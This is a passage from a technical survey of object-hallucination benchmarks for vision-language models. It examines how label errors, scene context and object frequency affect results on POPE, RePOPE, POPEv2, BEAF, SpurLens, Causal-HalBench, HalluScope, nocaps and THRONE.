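Even a model that used frequency correctly would do worse on the popular questions. Suppose it detects a blurred shape that is ten times as likely to occur when the object asked about is present as when it is absent. For a chair, which appears in about 11% of COCO images, this evidence raises the probability to 55%, so the model should say yes. For an object in 2% of images, it raises the probability to only 17%, so the model should say no. Both answers are the best guess for an ordinary COCO photograph, but POPE selects photographs in which the object is absent, so only the answer about the chair counts as an error. The scores therefore cannot distinguish this correct use of frequency from a bias that makes models expect common objects more often than they occur.

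### Categories that are hard to see or define

Models may also do badly on the popular questions because tables, chairs, cars and cups are difficult for reasons unrelated to their frequency. They are often small, partly hidden or in the background, and people disagree about what counts as one. Because the popular questions mostly cover only about five categories, almost any property those categories share could explain the lower scores.

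POPE's popular set can't rule this out. It contains more questions about missing chairs than the random set does, but they are the same kind of question. A better test would compare common and rare categories that are equally easy to recognise. Caption errors are uneven outside the ten most frequent categories, which suggests that ease of recognition matters.

People also find some categories harder to judge than others. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had crowd workers relabel COCO's 2017 validation images. The workers saw a boxed object with a suggested category, which they could accept or replace. The researchers also collected some labels without suggestions for comparison. Suggesting a category raised its probability of being chosen by 16.8 percentage points for kitchen objects, against 4.5 points for animals. POPE's questions also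 name the object in advance, and people presumably accept a vague shape on a worktop as a cup more readily than as a giraffe. However, cups are the only kitchen objects that often appear in POPE's popular questions, so this explanation applies to only a minority of those questions.

For *RePOPE*, two people re-examined all 500 POPE images and agreed on a new label of yes, no or ambiguous for each question. Among the negative questions, 1.3% of the random ones were ambiguous, compared with 4.4% of the popular ones and 7.3% of the adversarial ones. For example, it is unclear whether a motorcycle counts as a motorised "bicycle", and COCO's own labels are inconsistent about it. Ambiguity therefore increases from random to popular to adversarial questions, the same order in which the models' scores fall.

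### Objects that are present but unlabelled

Common objects are also more likely to appear in a photograph without being labeled, in which case POPE counts a correct yes as a hallucination. The new labels in *RePOPE* make it possible to estimate how much this affects the results. The study tested seventeen newer models, including versions of InternVL2.5, LLaVA-NeXT, Ovis2 and PaliGemma. The last two columns give the average number of false yes answers per model.

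| Questions | Object present | Ambiguous | False yes answers, original labels | False yes answers, new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.3% | 1.3% | 42.0 | 77.4 |
| Popular | 2.6% | 4.4% | 136.4 | 132.1 |
| Adversarial | 2.2% | 7.3% | 221.1 | 194.7 |

The increase for random questions comes from the yes questions. In the relabelling, 9.3% of these, about 140, turned out to be about objects that are not in the image, such as a "motorcycle" that is really a scooter. A model that answered yes to them was marked right under the original labels and is now marked wrong. The yes questions are the same in all three sets, so they add the same number of errors to each and do not affect the differences between sets.

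With the new labels, the average gap between adversarial and random questions falls from 179.1 false yes answers to 117.3, so about 65% of it remains. The gap between popular and random questions falls from 94.4 to 54.7, so about 58% remains. These figures slightly understate the remaining gaps, because the new labels also drop the ambiguous questions, most of which were adversarial. Measured as a share of the remaining negative questions, the adversarial gap is just under three-quarters of its original size.

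Missing labels explain only part of the reduction for the adversarial questions. The relabelling found that roughly 33 of them were about objects clearly present in the image. The gap shrank by 62 false yes answers, so even if every model had said yes to all 33, ambiguous questions would still have to explain at least the other 29. For the popular questions, missing labels could explain nearly the whole reduction.

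The surviving share is 72% for InternVL2.5-26B-MPO, which answered "yes" most often, but 52% for InternVL2.5-78B and PaliGemma2-3B, which made far fewer errors. For those two models, close to half of the apparent effect was due to the labels.

When label errors and unclear categories are set aside, models still wrongly confirm many more adversarial objects than random ones. The remaining difference could come from look-alike objects, from hard categories on which two careful people still agree, or from models using object frequency correctly.

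Some of the wrong yes labels may come from the way CHAIR matches words to objects rather than from mistakes by COCO's annotators. *RePOPE* gives the example of a mouse and keyboard labelled as a "laptop". CHAIR counts the word "computer" as "laptop", so if POPE's labels inherited this rule, a caption about a desktop computer could have caused the error.

### Missing boxes and wrong labels

Relabelling individual objects makes COCO look much less complete than this. Penquitt and colleagues increased the number of labelled objects in the 5,000 validation images by 40%, from 36,781 to 51,487. They asked workers to mark every possible instance of each category, draw a box around it and then confirm what it was, with at least eleven people judging each box. The original labels lacked 16,219 of the new boxes, about three per image.

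A POPE label can be correct even when some of COCO's boxes are missing. Suppose a photograph of a restaurant shows thirteen chairs and COCO's annotators outlined eight. The five missing boxes matter a great deal for testing an object detector, but the label still correctly records that the image contains chairs, so POPE would never use "chair" as a negative question. The label is wrong only if the annotators missed every chair, and even then one of the human captions may mention them.

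This is why 40% more objects is compatible with the much lower error rates in *RePOPE*. Only about 39 of the 1,500 popular questions were about objects clearly present, or fewer than one for every twelve images. Many of the extra boxes must be more objects from categories already labelled in the image, or objects too small to notice. When Penquitt and colleagues counted only objects that were at least 40 pixels high and whose category the workers largely agreed on, the number of missing boxes fell from 16,219 to 2,685.

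The size of the increase also depends on what counts as an object. Penquitt and colleagues found no explicit labelling rules for COCO, so they wrote their own. They also labelled individual members of groups that COCO had treated as a single region. In a separate check of 600 images, experts judged that the original annotations missed 13.1% of visible objects. Adding those objects would raise the total by about 15%, well short of the 40% increase, so the crowd workers probably counted more things as objects than the experts did.

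Missing instances could still affect POPE indirectly. Annotators are most likely to overlook small, hidden or crowded objects, and some photographs will contain such an object but no labelled instance of its category. The rate of this error has to be measured image by image, as *RePOPE* does, because it cannot be calculated from a count of missing boxes.

### The versions built on A-OKVQA and GQA

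Li and colleagues also built POPE questions for images from A-OKVQA and GQA, two datasets of questions about images. They listed the objects in each image with SEEM, an automatic segmentation tool, instead of using human labels. They also applied SEEM to COCO images. The table gives InstructBLIP's accuracy.

| Images and labels | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, human labels | 88.7% | 81.4% | 74.4% |
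| COCO, SEEM | 86.6% | 71.3% | 62.5% |
| A-OKVQA, SEEM | 85.8% | 75.0% | 65.5% |
| GQA, SEEM | 83.9% | 71.9% | 64.3% |

The scores fall in the same order on all three datasets. The paper does not say where the photographs in the two datasets besides COCO came from, but researchers generally understand both to draw on COCO's images, A-OKVQA directly and GQA through Visual Genome. If so, these versions change the selection of photographs and the labels but not the underlying collection, so the matching order is weaker evidence that the pattern extends beyond COCO. InstructBLIP had also trained on A-OKVQA, so Li and colleagues advise caution about its results there.

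Li and colleagues acknowledge that SEEM's label set may differ from the human annotations but do not list its categories. If they are mostly COCO's, the questions in the new versions are about much the same objects as before. If they also include surfaces such as walls and floors, popular questions could be about those instead, and the results would be harder to compare with the original results.

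The two COCO rows show how much the labels matter. With human labels, InstructBLIP's accuracy was 14.4 points lower on adversarial questions than on random ones. With SEEM's labels, the gap was 24.1 points, and InstructBLIP said yes to 71% of the adversarial negative questions, up from 45%. Li and colleagues attribute the lower scores to SEEM's finer segmentation, which they think makes the questions harder. SEEM may instead be missing objects. If it overlooks a chair beside a table, adversarial sampling is likely to select "chair" as an absent object, and a correct yes would then count as a hallucination. Random sampling would rarely select it. No one appears to have checked these labels by hand as *RePOPE* did for COCO, so it is unclear how much of the larger gap is real.

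BLIP, a smaller model fine-tuned to answer questions about images, fell from 91.0% accuracy on random questions to 82.4% on adversarial ones on the A-OKVQA images, less than half of InstructBLIP's drop. The size of the drop can therefore vary widely between models even when the photographs and labels are the same.

### Whether POPE still separates models

By 2025, the best models were close to the highest score that POPE's labels allow. In *RePOPE*, the seventeen models' average F1 scores on the original labels ranged only from 85.7% to 90.1%. This is partly because a model loses points when it answers correctly but the label is wrong.

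Suppose a model answered every clear question correctly, according to the new labels, and said yes to half of the ambiguous ones. On the original labels, its F1 would be about 90.7% for random questions and 88.4% for adversarial ones. Eleven of the seventeen models scored higher on the random questions, so it would rank twelfth there. It would rank first on the adversarial questions, but only by about a tenth of a point. Agreeing with the original labels on every ambiguous question would raise its F1 on the random questions to about 95%, but the gain would come from guessing COCO's conventions.

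With the corrected labels, average F1 ranges from 88.2% to 94.2% and the order changes. InternVL2.5-26B drops from first to tenth, while InternVL2.5-78B rises from twelfth to second. The smaller model had benefited from answering yes more often, because many of the original yes labels were wrong or ambiguous. A model released in 2026 is scored against the same original labels, so a gap of a point or two between it and an older model would mean little.

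The number of false yes answers still separates the models well. On the corrected adversarial questions, it ranges from 57 for PaliGemma2-3B to 464 for InternVL2.5-26B-MPO, out of roughly 1,500. Some of that range reflects how often the models answer yes in general, since PaliGemma2-3B also failed to confirm about 10% of the objects that were present, while InternVL2.5-26B-MPO missed almost none. Many models still score above 90% on questions about both present and absent objects after the labels are corrected, so *RePOPE* recommends using POPE alongside benchmarks with harder negative questions, such as DASH-B.

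## Experiments that separate scene context from object frequency

The evidence from Li and colleagues (2023) is correlational. They compared different objects, and a chair differs from a toaster in its frequency, the objects it usually appears with, its size and how easy it is to recognise. An experiment can change one of these and hold the others fixed. For example, a researcher could take a photograph of someone throwing a frisbee to a dog in a park, remove the dog and ask a model whether there is a dog in the image. The frequency of dogs in the training data is unchanged, and the park, the person and the frisbee still suggest a dog.

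If a model still answers yes when asked about a dog that has been removed from a photograph, the remaining scene may have prompted the error, which *HII-DPO* (2026) calls scene-conditioned hallucination. Alternatively, the model may tend to say yes about dogs in any photograph. Asking the same question about a scene where nobody would expect a dog, such as an office desk, helps to tell these explanations apart, because object frequency alone would produce the same error rate in both scenes.

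### Masking one object in a photograph

*Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces POPEv2, a benchmark built by removing objects in this way. The team, which includes several of POPE's makers, randomly sampled 500 photographs from COCO's 2017 training set, copied each one, and covered one object's bounding box in the copy with a black patch. The object had to take up between 5% and 25% of the image, so that it was neither trivially small nor most of the scene, and human annotators checked that it was no longer visible. The researchers then asked eleven models about the object in both versions. The table gives results for six of them.

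| Model | Visible objects confirmed | Masked objects rejected |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 95.4% | 49.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 92.8% | 66.2% |
| InternVL2-8B | 84.8% | 64.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 96.2% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 94.6% | 64.2% |

Nine of the eleven models rejected fewer than 70% of the masked objects. LLaVA-1.5-7B confirmed 255 of the 500. Within the Qwen2-VL family, the larger models did worse. The smallest model's rejection rate for masked objects was 30 percentage points higher than the largest model's, while its confirmation rate for visible objects was only about 6 points lower, so its advantage did not come simply from answering "no" more often.

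When several objects in a photograph were the right size, the researchers masked the one whose category was least frequent in the data they had collected. This made the categories more balanced than a random choice would have, since people would otherwise have dominated. The errors are therefore unlikely to be confined to COCO's most common categories, although the paper doesn't break them down by category. The balance can't be perfect, because some photographs contain a person and nothing else of a suitable size.

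POPEv2 has no second scene for comparison, so its scores alone do not show how often a model would say yes about the same objects in other scenes.

### Whether the black patch explains the errors

A black patch shows that something has been hidden, and its size and position give clues to what it was. If a leash runs from a person's hand to a low black rectangle, most people would guess that the rectangle hides a dog. A model that answers yes may be making the same reasonable inference, and a larger model may be better at it, which could explain the Qwen2-VL results. The patch could also make the test easier. It appears only when the correct answer is no, so a model that answered no whenever there was a patch would get every masked image right. Covering an equally large area elsewhere in the photograph, with the object still visible, would help to measure both effects.

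Blacking out an object makes an image unrealistic, which can change a model's output for reasons unrelated to the missing object. Filling the region with realistic background, called inpainting, avoids much of this problem. *What Do They See?* (2026), a study of driving models, uses inpainting for this reason.

In *BEAF*, Moon, Nam and colleagues (2024) edited POPE's 500 COCO photographs to make 1,727 copies, each with every instance of one object category removed and the background filled in. Human annotators corrected copies with leftover shadows or fragments, such as a cat's tail. When asked whether the object was present, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes for 93.9% of the originals and 61.4% of the edited copies. Across models, the rate for edited copies ranged from 31.6% for Shikra, which was trained to give objects' locations, to 84.7% for the larger version of InstructBLIP.

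LLaVA-1.5-7B therefore made more errors with inpainting than with POPEv2's black patches, so the patches are unlikely to be the main cause. The comparison is rough because the two benchmarks use different photographs and inpainting can also leave traces. Moon and colleagues checked their edits with CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches text. The average match score between the edited area and the object's name fell only from 53.7 to 47.9. Without a score for unrelated objects, it is hard to know how much of the original objects remained.

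*BEAF* also includes POPE's ordinary negative questions, which ask about other absent objects. Judging from the overall scores, LLaVA-1.5-7B said yes to about 21% of these questions, roughly a third of its rate for removed objects. Many of POPE's negative questions are about the most common categories, so frequency is a poor explanation for the difference. The removed objects had been part of the scene, and what remained still suited them.

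The 7-billion-parameter models made the most errors about removed traffic lights, vases and remotes, none of which is among COCO's ten most frequent categories. Moon and colleagues suggest that these objects may be too complex or too rare in the training data for models to recognise well. *Multi-Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2024) likewise hypothesises that models hallucinate more on objects that are less frequent in COCO, the opposite of the 2023 finding. Both effects could exist, since a model may mention common objects too readily in a caption but have more trouble judging whether a rare one is present.

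### Photographs that the models trained on

POPEv2's photographs come from a common training dataset, so memorization could also explain the results. A model may have learned that a particular photograph goes with the caption "a dog catching a frisbee" and answer from that memory rather than from a general link between frisbees and dogs. Li, Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of training by repeating their procedure with COCO's 2017 validation images, which they treat as unseen. They found that LLaVA-1.5 had a higher F1 score on these images and concluded that models hallucinate more on images they have seen.

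This result fits the memory explanation, but the comparison uses only one model and two different sets of photographs. F1 also combines errors about visible and masked objects, so the difference may not come entirely from hallucination. A better test would give the same photographs to two versions of a model, only one of which was trained on them.

The researchers also had LLaVA-1.5 write new captions for images from its own training data. CHAIR detected almost no hallucinated objects in the original training captions but many in the new ones. The model was therefore not just repeating mistakes from its training captions, one of the explanations Li and colleagues proposed in 2023. CHAIR would miss any invented objects outside COCO's categories, though.

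### The claim about the output layer

Li, Zhou and colleagues argue that the bias is mainly in the output layer, the last part of a language model, which converts its internal state into a score for each possible next word. In their example, the image contains a remote, a bed and a person. While LLaVA-1.5 wrote the caption, "TV" and "laptop" had higher average scores than other absent objects. They attribute this to how often TVs and laptops appear with remotes.

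The pattern is plausible, but the bed or the person could also have raised the score for "laptop", and both words might score highly for many indoor photographs. Editing out the remote and measuring the scores again would show how much of the increase the remote caused. A high score for an absent object also doesn't show that the output layer created the association, which may have formed earlier in the model.

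Their main evidence comes from linear probes, simple classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal states whether an object is present. They trained the probes on states from LLaVA-1.5-7B, using ordinary COCO photographs with and without dogs, and tested them on 177 photographs in which a black patch covered the dog. A probe on the image states from the last layer before the output was correct for 168 photographs (94.92%), while the model's own answers were correct for 143 (80.79%). The researchers conclude that the model had the right information but its output layer failed to use it.

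Apart from the general problems with probes, this test has three weaknesses:

- The correct answer was no for all 177 photographs, so a probe that leaned towards no would score well even if it had little information about dogs.
- Dogs may not be typical. LLaVA-1.5-7B rejected 81% of these masked dogs but only 49% of the masked objects in POPEv2.
- The probe averaged the states from all parts of the image, whereas the output layer receives only the state at the final position in the text. The model could have lost the information in between.

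The researchers also tested a method called Obliviate, which adjusts only the output layer, about 2% of the model's parameters. They collected phrases in which a model had hallucinated objects in its training images, then trained it to make those phrases less likely. LLaVA-1.5-7B's rejection rate for masked objects rose from 49.0% to 84.2%, and on a separate benchmark, the share of its captions with a hallucinated object fell from 46.7% to 34.7%.

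Some of the first gain came from the model answering "no" more often. The reported scores imply that it confirmed 82.0% of visible objects after the change, down from 95.4%. The fall in caption errors is stronger evidence that changing the output layer can reduce hallucination. It does not show that hallucination starts there, because a correction at the output layer can also suppress errors that arise earlier in the model.

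### The same absent object in different scenes

*SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) makes the comparison that POPEv2 lacks. For each object, GPT-4 suggested things that commonly appear with it, such as a road for a fire hydrant. An object detector then ranked photographs without the object by how clearly they showed each of these cues. The researchers asked models about the absent object in photographs from the top and bottom of the ranking, using 100 from each end for COCO. Because they asked about the same object in both groups, its frequency could not explain a difference in the answers.

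Five models answered yes for between 6.8% and 21.8% of the absent COCO objects when the cue was present, compared with 0.3% to 3.8% without it. These averages weight every category equally, so people and chairs do not dominate them. Hosseini and colleagues left out dining tables, keyboards and sports balls because COCO often leaves them unlabelled.

The gap is probably exaggerated, because the researchers tried many cues for each object and kept the one with the largest effect. Missing labels may also contribute, since a street scene is more likely than a kitchen to contain a fire hydrant that the annotators overlooked.

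A second experiment avoids most of the labelling problem. The researchers took COCO images that did contain the object and deleted the parts of the model's input that covered it. Three models answered yes for 34.8% to 40.0% of the deleted objects when the cue was present and 15.1% to 16.4% when it was not. The difference of 20 to 24 points is good evidence that context affects the answers, because the object was deleted in both cases. Even without the cue, the error rate was much higher than in unedited photographs, which suggests that deletion itself causes errors. POPEv2's patches may have a similar effect.

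The same paper gives a reason to doubt that the bias is mainly in the output layer. Hosseini and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the features from an image encoder, without a language model. These classifiers also recognised objects less well when the objects' usual cues were missing, and the average gap was about the same as for the full Qwen2-VL model. Missing an object that is present is a different error from hallucinating one, but the result shows that some dependence on context exists before the language model processes the image.

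### Replacing a companion in Causal-HalBench

*ORIC* (2025) points out that most benchmarks show objects in their usual settings, so a model can often answer correctly by relying on the setting. In *Causal-HalBench*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat co-occurrence as a confounder, meaning that it affects both which objects an image contains and how the model answers. They try to remove its influence by editing photographs to break up familiar combinations.

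The researchers started with 757 photographs from COCO's validation set. In each one, they selected a target object to replace and a context object that often appears with it. Google's Gemini then picked a replacement that would suit the space from a list of the objects that least often appear with the context object. For example, a banana might replace a keyboard beside a computer mouse. An image generator painted in the new object, and the researchers discarded poor results by hand, leaving 1,387 edited images. The objects seem to come from COCO's eighty categories, since the method relies on COCO's annotations and co-occurrence counts.

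The most relevant questions are about absent objects that often accompany the target. In the example, these might be a laptop or a chair. If the keyboard was prompting the model to report a laptop, replacing it should make the model more accurate. Xu and colleagues measure this with the Absent object Accuracy Change:

$$\text{AAC}=\text{Acc}(X_{cf},Q_a)-\text{Acc}(X,Q_a)$$

Here $X$ is the set of original images, $X_{cf}$ the set of edited ones and $Q_a$ the set of questions about absent objects. Two other metrics measure failures to recognise objects that are present: the fall in accuracy on the context object after the edit, and the share of newly painted objects that the model misses. The table gives the accuracies on absent objects as error rates.

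| Model | False yes, original | False yes, edited | Fall in accuracy on context object | New objects missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 24.8% | 14.6% | 5.4 points | 7.4% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 27.6% | 20.5% | 2.8 points | 29.3% |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 21.9% | 19.1% | 3.2 points | 14.9% |
| GPT-4o | 9.0% | 7.5% | 3.6 points | 12.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 18.9% | 17.8% | 4.5 points | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.4% | 1.9% | 1.8 points | 27.3% |
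| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 12.6% | 12.3% | 8.1 points | 21.4% |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 6.3% | 6.0% | 3.8 points | 14.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 5.2% | 5.0% | 3.6 points | 14.4% |

All nine models gave fewer false "yes" answers after the edit, as expected if co-occurrence contributes to these errors, but the change was small for most of them. The average error rate fell from 14.3% to 11.6%, and Kimi-VL and InternVL2.5 account for nearly three-quarters of that drop. For three models, the rate fell by only 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points, or fewer than ten of 2,774 answers.

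About four-fifths of the errors therefore remained when the associated object was gone, but object frequency didn't necessarily cause them. A desk and an office chair would still suggest a laptop after the keyboard was replaced with a banana, so the edit weakens the context without removing it. If COCO's annotators had missed a laptop in the photograph, a correct "yes" would also count as an error before and after the edit. The experiment can show that a particular associated object has an effect, but it probably understates the effect of the whole scene.

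The other two metrics are less useful here, even though Xu and colleagues call the share of missed new objects a hallucination rate. A model may miss the banana because it looks artificial, and they acknowledge that editing can leave flaws or damage nearby objects. The new objects may also be rare, since categories such as toasters and hair driers have low raw co-occurrence counts with almost everything. Painting the same objects into scenes where they usually appear would show whether the unfamiliar combination caused the misses.

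Xu and colleagues suggest that newer models may be more susceptible to these associations, partly because Qwen2.5-VL-7B missed many of the new objects. But that model had a general bias against answering yes. It confirmed only 70.0% of the context objects in the unedited photographs and had the lowest rate of false yes answers.

The captions changed in the opposite direction to the answers. All seven models that described the images had higher CHAIR scores on the edited images than on the full set. A model might write "keyboard" for the banana because a keyboard usually appears beside a mouse, or it might misidentify the banana because it is badly painted. The reported scores don't show which objects the models hallucinated, so they can't separate these explanations.

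### Choosing absent objects by PMI

HalluScope, a benchmark from Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, leaves the photographs unedited and changes how the absent objects are chosen. Instead of POPE's raw co-occurrence counts, it uses PMI, which corrects for how common each object is. For a candidate object $o_c$ and the set $O_I$ of objects in image $I$, the score is

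$$\text{score}_I(o_c)=\sum_{o_s\in O_I}\max\left(\text{PMI}(o_c,o_s),0\right)$$

The highest-scoring candidate that passes a check that it is absent from the image becomes the adversarial object. This largely keeps "person" from dominating the questions, because its PMI with any other object cannot exceed about 0.60 at its usual frequency in COCO.

Khayatan and colleagues selected COCO photographs with varied captions and at least three detected objects, then made two sets of 3,000 images. The first uses objects from COCO's labels. The second uses names supplied by Florence-2, an object detector with a much wider vocabulary. In a photograph of a baseball game, for example, the ten highest-scoring candidates included a baseball cap, a knee pad and a power outlet, none of which is among COCO's eighty categories. The table gives the share of questions about absent objects that each model answered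 yes.

| Model | COCO labels, random | COCO labels, PMI | Florence-2, random | Florence-2, PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 5.9% | 35.1% | 8.3% | 26.7% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 14.4% | 38.8% | 23.5% | 40.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 2.1% | 13.2% | 4.8% | 16.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2.8% | 18.5% | 6.0% | 20.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 8.9% | 45.4% | 12.8% | 37.6% |

Every model made many more errors on the objects chosen by PMI than on those chosen at random. The average gap was 23 points with COCO's labels and 17 points with Florence-2's. PMI tends to favour rare objects, so a preference for common ones would not produce this gap. However, the random objects are not matched to the PMI objects for frequency, and the power outlet in the baseball example suggests that some high PMI scores come from chance pairings of rare objects.

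Labelling errors are a bigger concern. The objects that best suit a scene are also the ones most likely to be there unnoticed, and the labels marking them absent came from automatic tools. In the baseball photograph, Florence-2 detected a baseball cap, a later check rejected it, and the cap then became the adversarial object. A batter's helmet looks like a cap, so a model that answers yes could be confusing the two.

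The researchers also used Qwen2-VL-7B to settle uncertain cases when making these labels. When its output was "no", the benchmark recorded "no" as the correct answer, and the model was likely to give the same answer when tested. Its low error rates are therefore not comparable with those of the other models. Label mistakes are less likely to explain the whole gap for InternVL3.5 or LLaVA-1.5, because that would require about three in ten of the objects labeled absent in the COCO-label set to be present.

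HalluScope's random questions also help interpret POPEv2. On COCO photographs, LLaVA-1.5-7B said yes to 8.9% of absent objects chosen at random, 45.4% of those chosen by PMI and 51.0% of objects covered by a black patch. The benchmarks use different questions and photographs, but a general tendency to say yes would not produce such a large increase.

The wording of a question can matter more than the choice of object. Khayatan and colleagues also asked questions that assumed the adversarial object was present, such as which logo was on the baseball cap. With COCO's labels, LLaVA-1.5-7B rejected the false assumption in only 6.3% of cases, but correctly answered no to 54.6% of direct questions about the same objects. The photographs and object frequencies were the same for both kinds of question, so neither explains the difference.

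### Which readings the experiments can exclude

The finding is now hard to dismiss as only an effect of measurement. SpurLens and Causal-HalBench keep the absent object the same and change what else is in the image, so the object's frequency can't be the whole explanation. HalluScope controls for frequency less strictly, by correcting for it when choosing objects. It also shows that models make similar errors about objects outside COCO's list. POPEv2 addresses missing labels, a separate measurement problem, because annotators checked that each object was hidden. On its own, it can't rule out a general tendency to say yes.

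POPEv2, Causal-HalBench and HalluScope cannot show whether models learned these associations from COCO or would learn similar ones from any large collection of photographs. All three use COCO images, and none compares models trained with and without COCO. Models could have learned even the baseball cap association from COCO. The dataset has no label for caps, but its photographs show players wearing them and its captions can mention them.

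*SpurLens* provides some evidence from outside COCO, using 100 categories from ImageNet, which has its own images and labels. Across the five models, the rate of "yes" answers about absent objects was 5.2% to 18.8% when a cue was present and 0.2% to 1.9% when it was not. This favours a general tendency to answer "yes" when a cue is present, but there are two caveats. ImageNet usually labels only one object per image, so some of the "absent" objects may have been there, and the models may have trained on COCO.

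Research on CLIP, which many vision-language models use as their image encoder, comes closer to changing the training data. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) tested versions trained on LAION-400M, a large set of web images and captions. Accuracy on artificial images of paired concepts had a correlation of 0.97 with the PMI of the two words in that set. Accuracy was 14 points higher for pairs in the top 5% of PMI values than for pairs in the bottom 5%. A model can therefore become sensitive to which things appear together without training on COCO, at least when it is recognising objects that are present.

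Frequency also matters for recognition. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma et al., 2025) tested CLIP on combinations of objects that never appeared together in its training data. How often each object had appeared individually accurately predicted CLIP's performance on these combinations. A model could therefore depend on both scene context and object frequency. The scene would suggest which objects to expect, and frequency would affect how well the model can check whether they are there.

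## Tests with longer category lists

A benchmark limited to COCO's eighty categories cannot count an invented lamp or helmet, so several studies have scored models with other lists. Their results bear on whether a model that often invents objects in COCO photographs also does so elsewhere, and on whether the most common objects in another dataset account for a disproportionate share of the errors there. These are separate questions, because a model's error rate could double on new photographs without its errors favouring common objects, or stay the same while its errors moved from chairs to lamps. A total is enough to answer the first question, but the second needs a count of errors for each category, which most of these studies do not give.

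Most of the models in these studies date from 2022 to 2024, so their error rates are a poor guide to how current models perform. The differences between datasets are still informative.

### Captioners on nocaps

*Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2022) compares hallucination on COCO and nocaps, a benchmark for captioning objects that COCO's captions do not cover. The nocaps photographs come from Open Images, which has 600 object classes. The researchers merged these into 139 broader categories to calculate CHAIR, but they do not say how many of the 139 match COCO's 80. Every captioner in the study had its final training on COCO's captions. The table gives the share of captions with a hallucinated object.

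| Captioner | COCO | nocaps, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP Large | 8.8% | 10.5% |
| OFA Large | 8.9% | 10.2% |
| OFA Large, with CIDEr training | 8.1% | 12.4% |
| VinVL Base | 10.0% | 21.2% |
| VinVL Base, with CIDEr training | 10.9% | 32.1% |
| CLIP encoder and text decoder, COCO captions only | 11.6% | 33.5% |
| Same, trained on Visual Genome captions first | 9.8% | 13.9% |
| Same, trained on three million web captions first | 10.9% | 14.5% |

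All the captioners hallucinated more on nocaps, with increases ranging from just over 1 percentage point to almost 22. The Open Images labels are far from complete, but missing labels are unlikely to explain the large increases, because CHAIR detected a hallucinated object in only about a tenth of the captions that BLIP and OFA wrote for the same photographs.

For the last three rows, Dai and colleagues kept the image encoder and text decoder the same and varied only the captions used before the final training on COCO. The version that had learned to write captions only from COCO hallucinated in a third of its nocaps captions. Training first on Visual Genome's captions reduced this to 13.9%. Visual Genome's photographs come from COCO's collection, so the extra training mainly added descriptions, not new kinds of scene. This suggests that many of the errors came from the narrow range of things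 COCO's captions mention.

Some of the improvement may come from more cautious captions. Visual Genome's captions are short, and the model trained on them mentioned 0.24 fewer objects per nocaps caption. It also used vaguer words, such as "a large black machine" for a printer. Fewer mentions cannot explain the whole change, because the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated also fell, from 24.2% to 9.0%.

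The results for CIDEr training, which rewards a model for matching COCO's captions, support the same conclusion. The training lowered OFA's hallucination rate by 0.8 points on COCO but raised it by 2.2 on nocaps. It raised VinVL's rate by 0.9 points on COCO and 10.9 on nocaps. Testing on COCO alone would therefore have missed most of the increase in hallucination.

Dai and colleagues do not tally the hallucinated words, so their study does not show whether these were still COCO's common objects. In their example captions, some were and some were not. The captioner trained only on COCO described a soccer ball on the ground as lying "on a table", and the printer as a pair of scissors on a piece of paper. Tables are among COCO's most common objects, but scissors are not. In another example, OFA added a mirror to a chest of drawers, though "mirror" is not one of COCO's eighty categories.

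### The case for testing on COCO

The best defence of COCO as a test set comes from Kaul, Li and colleagues (2024), in *THRONE*, a benchmark for hallucination in long descriptions. They give three reasons for using it:

- Its labels are nearly complete for each image. If a photograph contains many books, at least one should have a label, even if annotators missed the rest. Kaul and colleagues put this image-level completeness at about 99%.
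- Many models have trained partly on COCO, so they should be familiar with its categories.
- Its photographs show complex scenes, which give a model plenty to describe.

The 99% is much higher than the 83% that the Open Images team reported for COCO. Even at the lower figure, though, more than 99% of the "absent" labels for a typical photograph would be correct. *RePOPE* also found few wrong "absent" labels when it relabelled the images, though more among common categories than among randomly chosen ones. Missing labels are harder to avoid with a longer list, because annotators have more categories to check in every photograph. A rise in measured hallucination on such a list may therefore be partly due to more missing labels.

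A list of familiar categories gives a fairer test of whether a model describes what is in an image, because unfamiliarity with a word like "bench" can't explain why the model calls something else a bench. But the same familiarity makes it impossible to tell whether the model's tendency to report benches comes from COCO or from photographs in general.

*THRONE* also avoids some of CHAIR's scoring mistakes. It asks each model to describe the image in detail. Three versions of FLAN-T5, an open language model, then each answer three differently worded questions about whether the description implies that a given object is present. A judgement counts only if all nine answers agree. If a description calls a fruit display "inviting" to shoppers, CHAIR counts a hallucinated person, but *THRONE* can avoid this mistake because the phrase does not imply that any shoppers are in the picture. From a manual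 check, Kaul and colleagues estimate that 4.3% of *THRONE*'s judgements are wrong, compared with 8.8% of CHAIR's.

They also checked whether models were confusing similar objects, such as a squash racket and a tennis racket. Of 71 wrongly reported objects in 90 descriptions of COCO images, only two were plausible confusions of this kind. Such confusions may explain some errors on yes-or-no questions, but they seem to explain few errors in long descriptions.

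### Rates and rankings on Objects365

Kaul and colleagues repeated the evaluation on 5,110 photographs from Objects365 to test whether their results held beyond COCO. *GLSim* (2025), a study of hallucination detection, notes that Objects365 images are more varied and more densely labelled than COCO's. Researchers generally regard the dataset's 365 categories as covering nearly all of COCO's eighty, so mentions of absent people, chairs and tables can still count as errors. Kaul and colleagues report that none of the eleven models had trained on Objects365.

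The table gives the share of reported objects that were absent from the image, calculated from the published precision scores for seven of the models. The "all mentions" columns pool every reported object. The "per category" columns show the average of the shares for each category, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

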